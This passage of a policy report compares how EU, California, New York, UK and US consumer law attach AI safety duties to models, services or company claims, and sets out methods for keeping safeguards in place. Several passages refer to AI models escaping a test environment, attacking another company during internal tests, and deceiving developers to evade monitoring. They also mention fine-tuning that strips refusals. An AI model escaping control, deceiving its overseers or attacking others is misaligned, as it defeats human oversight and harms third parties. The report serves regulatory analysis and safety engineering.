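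When another company builds a product on the model, the provider keeps its duties for the model and the builder takes on those for the finished system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But if the provider has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes responsible for the model as well.

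California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so a developer can send a model to outside testers without publishing a report. But giving a partner a model to build into a search engine would probably count, even before the partner showed the product to anyone. If these laws had applied to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2022, OpenAI might have had to publish a report before the tests in India began.

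### New models and changed models

Under the EU's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the provider does to the model afterwards is part of that same life and never creates a new model. A company therefore can't escape its duties by renaming an updated model, but it doesn't automatically have to start its compliance work again after an update.

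For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice requires every signatory to reassess the risks and update its report to the Commission's AI Office when something has materially undermined its case for accepting them. OpenAI promises to do this in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new integrations, access to additional tools, and more computation when the model answers. A company that makes one deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This rule could cover adding a browser to an old model, or a mode like Deep Think, even when the weights stay the same.

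The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The earlier model normally needs to have gone through the full process, and the company needs to know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the company can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause severe harm
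- it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- the company knows of no difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk

If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence. It is stricter than OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, because the company must also compare tools and safeguards. A cheaper version of a chat model might qualify easily, but it might not if it came with a browser, even if it scored lower than the original on benchmarks.

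SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither defines the term. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides which changes qualify. It could count any new tool or only large training runs, and would comply with the law either way if it followed its own criteria. The reports must list a model's intended uses and the languages and kinds of output it supports, but they don't have to give safety results for each product.

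### The EU's one-third test

A downstream developer that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the AI Act if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as an indicative criterion, so the legal test is still whether the model changed significantly.

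Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 10 × 10^24, so a company that used 12 × 10^24 operations to modify the model would normally become a provider, while one that used 8 × 10^24 normally would not.

Many developers don't know how much compute went into the model they are modifying. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields.

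A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will reach the threshold for becoming a provider only in exceptional circumstances. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explained that many European businesses modify existing models, and that a small modification should not bring every duty.

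The problem is that the threshold rises with the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, someone could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify it and remain below one-third. That is nine times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. California's earlier, vetoed bill avoided this by setting a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

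SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. The original training counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute. A start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model using much less compute than that has no duties under the law.

### Internal use

The AI Act's model rules mostly don't cover purely internal use. But a model can still count as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights. A model that sorts a bank's loan applications could count, but an unreleased research model that only the developer's engineers use probably would not. Once a company releases a model, its risk assessment must also cover earlier stages of the model's life.

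SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover a company's internal use of its models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

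These rules could have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model in July 2026 if its training had passed 10^26 operations. A half-trained model is harder to classify because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run intended to pass that threshold, but the definition of a frontier model refers to compute already used.

### A browser agent under the three laws

Suppose an AI company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it. Someone then fine-tunes the model with 5% of that, or 10^25 operations, gives it a browser and sells it as an agent that books travel. The duties depend mostly on whether the AI company or an independent start-up does this.

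| Law | AI company builds and sells the agent | Start-up builds and sells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI company's model duties continue; under the Code, it must reassess before release if the change materially undermines its earlier case | AI company keeps its duties for the original model; start-up has duties for the agent as a system, but normally none for the model |
| SB 53 | AI company must apply its framework, and publish a new report if its criteria make this a substantial modification | AI company's report covers the original model; start-up has no duties |
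| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, with a current disclosure statement | As in California |

If the AI company builds the agent, the EU rules are clearest about the browser, because the Code lists extra tools as a reason to reassess. In California, the answer depends more on the company's framework. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could help the attorney general argue that the browser is part of the model. But the law defines a frontier model by its training, and connecting a model to a browser doesn't train it, so a company could reasonably conclude that only the fine-tuning counts as a modification.

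If a start-up builds an agent on an AI company's model, nobody has a clear duty under the model rules to test the finished agent for dangerous abilities. The AI company must consider in advance how others might use its model, but it may never see the finished agent. The start-up must still meet separate EU rules on the agent itself, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Different facts could change the start-up's position:

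- **It can't estimate the original compute.** The EU's substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The start-up used 10^25, so it would normally become a provider even though it trained the model by only 5%.
- **It uses 40% instead of 5%.** That is 8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the original, so it would normally become a provider in the EU. It would still be below 10^26 and outside the two American laws.
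- **It uses 60%.** At 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer in California and New York as well. With less than $500 million in revenue, it would have only the basic duties.
- **The small training run changes the risk significantly.** The Commission could treat the start-up as a provider despite the 5% figure, because the one-third test is only a guide.

The AI company's duties could also change with the number of operations used or the launch date. If the original model had used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not have covered that model at first. Adding 5% more operations would bring the total to 1.008 × 10^26, making it a frontier model, and the company would owe a report when it released the agent. In New York, the reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, so a launch on 31 December 2026 would come before it.

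### Why legislators chose compute

California's legislators wanted to follow the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the findings in SB 53. They also recognised that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. SB 53 drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

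A California State Assembly committee first added a $100 million revenue threshold to protect smaller start-ups. In response to opponents of the bill, legislators later raised it to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold when the law passed.

Compute is also more practical than a test of dangerous abilities because a company can estimate it before training, when it still has time to prepare, and a number is less open to dispute than a judgement about risk. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider these qualities when it reviews the definitions each year. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is harder with compute because developers often keep the figures secret.

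The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Risks that compute misses

When a law attaches duties to the model, at least one company remains responsible for the model wherever it is offered. A provider that sells a model through an app, an API and three cloud platforms has the same core duties in each case. This improves on promises such as OpenAI's commitment on objectivity, which covers ChatGPT but not a travel company's assistant.

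Training compute is a much weaker guide to what happens after release. Ansari found that outsiders can remove a model's refusals by training it further. This is a particular problem for the one-third test, because removing a safeguard can take far less compute than adding a major ability. The Commission can look beyond the percentage to the change in systemic risk, but a start-up that relies on the percentage will probably never check whether it has made the model more dangerous.

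A company can add tools or a harness to a model without any training. SB 53 can still cover the resulting harm, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that a model causes together with other software, as long as the model materially contributed. A company's framework therefore has to address agents, but the law doesn't clearly specify when adding a tool requires a new public report.

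Small models can also fall outside SB 53's scope. If a company distils a large model into a smaller one that takes less than 10^26 operations to train, the law doesn't make clear whether the larger model's compute counts towards the total. The smaller model may still have weaker refusals, as GPT-6 Luna did.

The Code's test is whether a change has undermined the earlier case for safety. This is better than covering every modification and every tool, because most of them are harmless and thousands of businesses would have to produce paperwork about them. But the test depends on the provider's judgement and can't easily cover changes that the provider never sees.

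### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be €600 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

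The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have fined any of them yet. Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

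California said that breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

One part of the definition requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models did get around controls in July, but escaping a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and the law excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead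 of vetoing it.

An incident can therefore fall outside the reporting rule even though the law covers the model and the company's internal use of it. The state also has no routine way to check whether the company followed its own framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

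The attorney general investigated OpenAI and served a subpoena at the end of September. But the lawsuit that followed in November relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the competition law, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. Neither law requires the state to show how much compute OpenAI used or that anyone was injured.

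## Laws that attach duties to the service or to the company's statements

Some laws impose duties based on what a service does or what a company says, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services based on how they work, and California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can act as companions. Consumer protection law applies to what a company tells its customers, whatever it sells. Under all of these laws, two products built on the same model can be subject to quite different duties.

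### The Online Safety Act's three tests

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, mainly with social media and search engines in mind. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, according to Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library. Ofcom, the regulator, enforces them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the kinds of service that the Act covers:

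- user-to-user services, where people can share messages, images or other content with one another
- search services, which let people search more than one website or database
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio

User-to-user and search services have the heaviest duties. They must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. A pornography service that is neither user-to-user nor search has few duties beyond using "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. A chatbot has no duties if it interacts only with its user, does not search several sites and cannot produce pornography.

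Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. The illegal-content duties apply to material that users can share with each other or find through a search. If a chatbot looks up a news story and then draws a picture without searching, the lookup may make the chatbot a search service, but the duties still don't cover the picture.

Rei-Anderson (2026), a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, doubts in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the duties would cover even the news story. The Act defines search results as a response to a search request made by the user, but here the chatbot is searching on the user's behalf. Rei-Anderson also questions a broader reading from 2024, when Ofcom said that if people can create chatbots on a site and offer them to other users, whatever those chatbots write or draw is user-generated content. Under the Act, content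 counts as user-generated only if other users might encounter it through the service, which is unlikely for a reply in a private chat.

### Grok inside X and on its own

The Act treats Grok differently depending on where people use it.

| Question | Grok inside X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Can users share content with each other? | Yes; X is a user-to-user service, and an AI image that someone posts there counts as user content | Not in a private chat; an image is in scope if people can share it with other users of the chatbot |
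| Does it search several sites or databases? | Makes little difference, because X is already covered | Searching could make it a search service, but would not bring in images it makes without searching |
| Can it produce pornography? | X must keep children from encountering pornography | Yes, within xAI's terms, so the age-check rules apply |
| What must the company do about illegal images? | Assess the risk, limit their spread and remove them quickly | Nothing under the Act, if the images stay between the user and the chatbot |

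Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the sexualised images that people were making with Grok. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of these images spreading and to take them down. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is also checking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Because this duty depends on a change to the service, it can cover features added to an existing product even if the model stays the same.

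On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A user can make such an image there without searching the web or showing it to another user, so the illegal-content duties don't apply. If the image is pornographic, xAI has to check the user's age, which may stop children from seeing the image but doesn't protect the person depicted. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

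The Online Safety Act therefore gives companies duties when users share an image, although the person pictured may be harmed as soon as someone makes it. On 6 February, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, became a criminal offence. A person could now commit a crime using a chatbot whose maker had no duty under the Act to prevent it.

The distinction also applies within X. When @Grok replies with an image in public, other users can see it. But on Rei-Anderson's reading, the illegal-content duties probably don't apply to an image that someone makes in the Grok tab and never posts.

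Data protection law avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to the use of personal data. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February, covering how they developed and deployed Grok.

Ofcom's investigation of X has not yet produced a decision. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the child-safety part of the case for the time being, without making findings, and kept the part about illegal content. It aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

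If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision, whereas X and xAI changed the rules for Grok's images twice in one week in January.

### The promise to cover every chatbot

On 16 February 2026 the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all AI chatbot providers follow the illegal-content duties. Two weeks later, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) acknowledged that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. A chatbot that answered only from its underlying model and had no way to share content remained unregulated.

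Parliament has since given ministers the power to impose the duties but has not imposed them itself. The power is in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. It lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. This definition would cover standalone Grok, the Grok tab and a shop's AI assistant. The regulations could require risk assessments and let Ofcom fine providers, including foreign ones with links to Britain.

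Ministers have until 31 December 2026 to present either draft regulations or a progress report to Parliament, and they do not appear to have presented a draft yet. On 16 November, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) still described the Act's duties as applying to user-to-user and search services. In it, Murray, the minister for online safety, announced stronger codes for those services, which recommend that relevant providers use technology to find previously unidentified child abuse images. Until ministers use the new power, the provider of a standalone chatbot that generates such an image has no matching duty.

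Even with regulations, the old duties might not suit chatbots well. Rei-Anderson points out that the duties require a platform to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, whereas a chatbot can cause harm in a private conversation. A site that hosts thousands of downloadable models might be unable to assess each one, and a chatbot company might decide it had to monitor private chats. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects chatbots would need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act that is already too prescriptive.

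The new power lets ministers address some of these objections. They can write duties that are "similar" rather than identical to the existing ones, and can exempt particular kinds of AI service. For example, they could require chatbot companies to test whether their image tools make illegal pictures, while exempting sites that only host models. The privacy problem is harder to solve, because a company can't catch every illegal request without examining what people ask for.

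The power covers only illegal content and the use of AI for certain serious offences, so it may not apply to a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. The government dealt with that risk separately in July, when it announced that chatbots would have to introduce breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

### California's companion chatbot law

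Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that both children and adults in Britain use chatbots for companionship. But according to the law firm CMS, Britain's online safety law may not cover an app such as Replika, where people talk to an AI companion and not to each other.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers such apps directly. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. As enacted, the law applies to an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations.

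The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots that people use only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical help
- characters in video games that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions

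Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in California must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

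SB 243 applies to the company that offers the chatbot to users. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on another firm's model therefore has to comply, however little compute it has used. SB 53 does not cover these small downstream developers.

It is harder to tell whether SB 243 covers a general assistant. The table applies its wording to some common products.

| Product | Probably covered? | Reason |
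|---|---|---|
| App that offers an AI friend or partner | Yes | It exists to meet social needs |
| General assistant that remembers past chats and talks about the user's life | Yes | It can sustain a relationship, and people use it for more than work |
| General assistant with no memory and a plain manner | Uncertain | It can still discuss loneliness, but has less ability to sustain a relationship |
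| Bank's help assistant | No | People use it only for customer service |
| Voice mode in a phone app | Depends on the assistant | The exclusion for speakers covers stand-alone devices, not apps |
| Kitchen speaker that sets timers | No | It keeps up no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions |

The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so an assistant may be covered even if the company built it for work. The exclusion for business tools applies only if people use the bot for nothing else. An assistant that helps someone with spreadsheets and also consoles them would have trouble qualifying for it.

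A product can also move into or out of the definition without a new model. The kitchen speaker could lose its exclusion if the company gave it a memory and a warm personality. A voice mode might strengthen the case that an assistant is a companion because speech can sound more human than text. Grok's companion characters fit the definition easily, but the @Grok account fits it less well because it mostly answers individual posts.

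Australia may adopt a narrower test than California's. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house of parliament has passed an amendment about chatbots "designed to simulate emotional intimacy" and to encourage dependence in place of human relationships. A regulator would find it easier to apply this to an app sold as a virtual girlfriend than to a general assistant whose users grew attached to it. California's wording covers more of these general assistants, but it leaves companies less sure of their duties.

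### Safety claims under consumer protection law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh the injury.

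Neither test mentions models, compute or kinds of service. If a company advertises that its assistant never shares health information, the claim can be deceptive whether the assistant leaks that information in a chat, through a voice feature or while filling in forms as an agent.

In 2014 the FTC accused Snapchat, a messaging app, of misleading people by saying that their messages would disappear. The deletion feature worked only in Snapchat's own app, so recipients could open messages in other companies' apps and keep them. Snapchat settled. An AI company could face a similar complaint if it advertised a safeguard in general terms but ran it only in its own chat app.

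Whether a claim is deceptive depends heavily on its wording. OpenAI's promise about objectivity covers only its own products, so a slanted assistant that a travel company builds on OpenAI's models doesn't make the promise false. If OpenAI had told customers that its models were always objective, the assistant's answers could be evidence of deception. Enforcement could therefore lead companies to make narrower or fewer promises.

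Some safety commitments may also be hard to enforce as claims to customers. X's statement that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation is vague enough that X could call it a statement of attitude. Someone can check xAI's numerical limit on dishonest answers, but few people choose a chatbot because of a threshold in a safety framework. The FTC would have a stronger case over a specific claim on a sales page.

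### The FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating the two companies after news of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking at these and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers.

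The FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios the next day. The details come from one person familiar with the investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's article, relays that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for:

- documents about security incidents
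- documents about the company's safeguards
- marketing materials
- documents setting out its privacy policies

FTC staff could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew and did. For example, if a company advertised strong monitoring, the incident records might show which of its systems it actually monitored.

The same source said the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations and make top executives testify. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

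A civil investigative demand is a legal order to hand over evidence, which the FTC can issue before it decides whether to sue. It is not a finding that either company broke the law. The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company over these incidents, and it could still close the investigation without filing one.

The FTC might find it difficult to build a case over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models attacked another company during internal tests, so the FTC would have to connect the failure to a claim that misled OpenAI's customers or to an injury to consumers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It normally seeks an order prohibiting the conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

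### What each kind of law catches

Four cases show how the laws differ. The table covers only the laws discussed here and the compute-based laws of the EU, California and New York.

| Case | Compute-based laws | Service-based laws | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes an illegal image that the user keeps private | Mostly miss it, since their main duties concern much larger risks | Online Safety Act misses it for now, apart from age checks if it is pornographic | Catches a false claim that the chatbot blocks such images; may catch serious injury |
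| A start-up offers an AI companion built on another firm's model | Normally give the start-up no model duties | SB 243 covers it; Online Safety Act may not | Catches false claims and some serious injuries |
| A company connects an old model to a browser | EU code can require a new assessment; California depends on the company's framework | Catch it only if the new product fits a category | Catches existing safety claims that the browser makes false |
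| An unreleased model gets out of a test | Can cover internal use, though the incident may not be reportable | Miss it, because the model has no users | Catches it only if the company misled customers or the incident injured consumers |

Compute-based laws are the only ones here that reliably apply before a company offers a product. They suit dangers that come mostly from a model's abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon. For harms that depend on how people use a product, a service-based law usually works better because it can cover a small company with a cheap model.

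The drawback is that lawmakers have to describe the service in advance. Britain wrote its categories around sharing and searching, which left out chatbots that do neither. California's law instead tests what a chatbot can do for its user. That test will probably hold up better as products change, although companies will argue about what it covers. The UK government could avoid repeating this problem by keeping the broad definition of an AI service in its regulations and varying the duties by risk.

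Consumer protection law needs no such list, so it can apply to products that legislators did not foresee. But it mostly works after something has gone wrong, and the FTC has little to enforce against a company that makes few promises. An anonymous developer who fine-tunes a small model to undress people in photographs, and makes no claims about safety, could avoid most of the duties in the table. Britain has turned to criminal law for such tools, and its Crime and Policing Act creates new offences that target generators of intimate images and child abuse material.

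## Methods for keeping safeguards in place when products change

Most AI laws leave companies to notice when a product change has weakened safeguards. Companies can borrow methods for this from safety engineering. They can list every product surface, decide in advance which changes need a review, record why old test results still apply, run the same tests on every surface, and check after launch that the safeguards are still on.

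### An inventory with named owners

An inventory lists every deployment surface and, for each one, the available models, accepted inputs, safeguards and one person responsible for those safeguards. When xAI limited Grok's image tools on the @Grok account to subscribers in January 2026, the tools stayed open through the edit button, the Grok tab, the app and the website. An inventory with a separate row for each route would have made this visible. Naming the person responsible matters because xAI ran some of these routes and X ran others.

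The inventory should include surfaces that have no customers. In July 2026 OpenAI monitored most of its staff's coding agents but not its hacking tests. A row for those tests with an empty monitoring column would have made the gap obvious, although OpenAI might still have accepted it.

Teams may forget to add a surface to the inventory, so the company should compare it with records that are hard to avoid creating, such as bills, API keys and logs of chip use. If the logs show a model producing output for a job that isn't in the inventory, someone has to identify the job. For a partner's product, the owner could be the employee who manages the contract.

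### Changes that trigger a review

If a company lists in advance which changes trigger a review, it doesn't have to rely on a team that is about to launch a product to decide whether that product needs one. The best triggers are facts that staff can see without running a test, such as whether a model now has access to a browser.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to check before launch |
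|---|---|---|
| New weights, including from fine-tuning or compression | The model refuses as it did in earlier tests | Refusals and honesty; dangerous capabilities if ability may have risen |
| New tools or harness | The model can only write, not act | Harmful actions, including over long tasks |
| More computation for each answer | Earlier tests used the strongest setting | Dangerous capabilities at the new setting |
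| New modality | Filters can read what users send | The same requests in the new form |
| Customers write the system prompt | The model gets the company's instructions | Behaviour without those instructions |
| New kinds of user | The company knows who is asking | Age checks and contract terms |
| Zero data retention | Investigators can read a flagged conversation | Which kinds of abuse the company can still detect |

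If many kinds of product change require a full review, a company could have more reviews than it can handle. One solution is for the person responsible for the product to answer a few questions about each change, and to send it for a full review only if an answer raises a concern. That person also wants to launch on time and may be tempted to answer too favourably, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the changes that skipped the full review.

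Risk can also rise when the company changes nothing, for instance because outsiders find a new jailbreak or build a better harness. Regular reviews help catch these increases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whether or not a company has released anything. Participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which a review tied to launches could miss. But a company might make a dangerous change the day after a regular review, so it also needs reviews triggered by changes.

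### Reusing earlier evidence

Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that wants to reuse old test results for a new product can write a short safety case.

A safety case has to specify which system it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and thoughtful tests, but could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without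 these details, nobody can judge whether the argument extends to a new agent built on the same model. Google DeepMind may have intended the case only as research, since the reviewers found no clear sign that it had informed a launch decision.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer justify how long its safety case remains valid and describe what behaviour would invalidate it. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level too. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose improvement would make this assumption false.

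OpenAI has adopted part of this idea by promising, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Unless OpenAI publishes those conditions, outsiders can't check whether they have occurred.

A company that wanted to add image uploads to a chat app might write an argument like this:

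| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System covered | Version 3 of the model, in the chat app, with the input filter on and no tools |
| Evidence reused | March tests of dangerous capabilities, which included images |
| Why it still applies | The weights and the amount of reasoning are the same as in March |
| New evidence | Refusal tests with the key part of each request in a picture |
| Expires | After six months, or sooner if the company changes the weights, adds a tool or removes the filter, or if safe responses in a monthly test fall below 97% |

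If the company later added a browser, the argument would expire that day, even if every test score had stayed the same.

### Testing 720 combinations

Suppose a company offers four models on six surfaces, accepts text, images and audio, and has ten rules about what the models must refuse. That makes 720 combinations to test. For one of them, testers check whether the cheapest model, running in the browser agent, refuses a spoken request for help with fraud. If testers try 200 prompts for each combination and a person spends a minute checking each answer, the checking takes 2,400 hours. Updating one model means retesting 180 combinations, and adding a seventh surface creates 120 more.

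Where possible, testers should use the same prompts on every surface.

The company can reduce the work in two stages.

| Approach | Calculation | Full tests | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 4 × 6 × 3 × 10 | 720 | 2,400 |
| Test a shared filter once for each model and modality | (4 × 3 × 4) + (4 × 6 × 3 × 6) | 480 | 1,600 |
| Also rank the remaining combinations by risk | 48 + 108 + 54 | 210 | 700 |

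The second row covers the case where one filter enforces four of the ten rules on all six surfaces. The filter should treat a message the same way wherever it comes from, so testers can run the full tests on one surface instead of six, which reduces the tests for those four rules from 288 to 48. They still have to confirm that the filter is connected in each of the 72 combinations of model, surface and modality, which they can do by sending a harmless message that it should block.

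This shortcut can miss a filter that is connected but works badly on one surface. For example, the filter might fail to catch a harmful job that an agent has split into steps that each look harmless. A fault in a shared filter can also affect all six surfaces at once.

The other six rules leave 432 combinations, which the company can rank by risk. Barrett and colleagues judge risk by how severe the harm would be, how exposed people are to it and how well someone could control it. In this example, the company tests the riskiest quarter (108 combinations) and a random sixth of the other 324 (54 combinations).

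The ranking may be wrong. If only one of the 324 lower-ranked combinations has a serious failure, the sample has a five-in-six chance of missing it. If ten do, the sample has about a 16% chance of missing all of them. The company should therefore choose a new random sample each time.

Testing only the most capable model would be quicker still, with 180 combinations, but it would miss problems like GPT-6 Luna's weaker biology refusals.

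Even if all 200 answers in a full test are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That makes 200 prompts too few to test for a severe harm in a heavily used product.

### Checking that safeguards are on

Tests before launch can't detect a filter that someone turns off a month later. Small updates can also do severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues cite two cases in which a single accepted change did so under ordinary oversight. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

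A company can check its safeguards by regularly sending harmless test messages that the safeguards should block. It should send them from an ordinary account on the real product, which is how journalists found that Grok's image tools still worked. If a message gets through, the system alerts whoever is responsible for that product, who can restore the previous version. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the damage if the check fails.

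Sending a test message that should trigger an alert is a more reliable check than counting alerts from real users, because a sudden drop in alerts could mean either that abuse has fallen or that a classifier has stopped working. A test message doesn't show that the safeguard catches difficult cases, so the company still needs to repeat some full tests.

An AI company may not be able to send test messages through a partner's product unless the contract allows it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can no longer check the safeguards on those copies.

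### The FDA's change control plans

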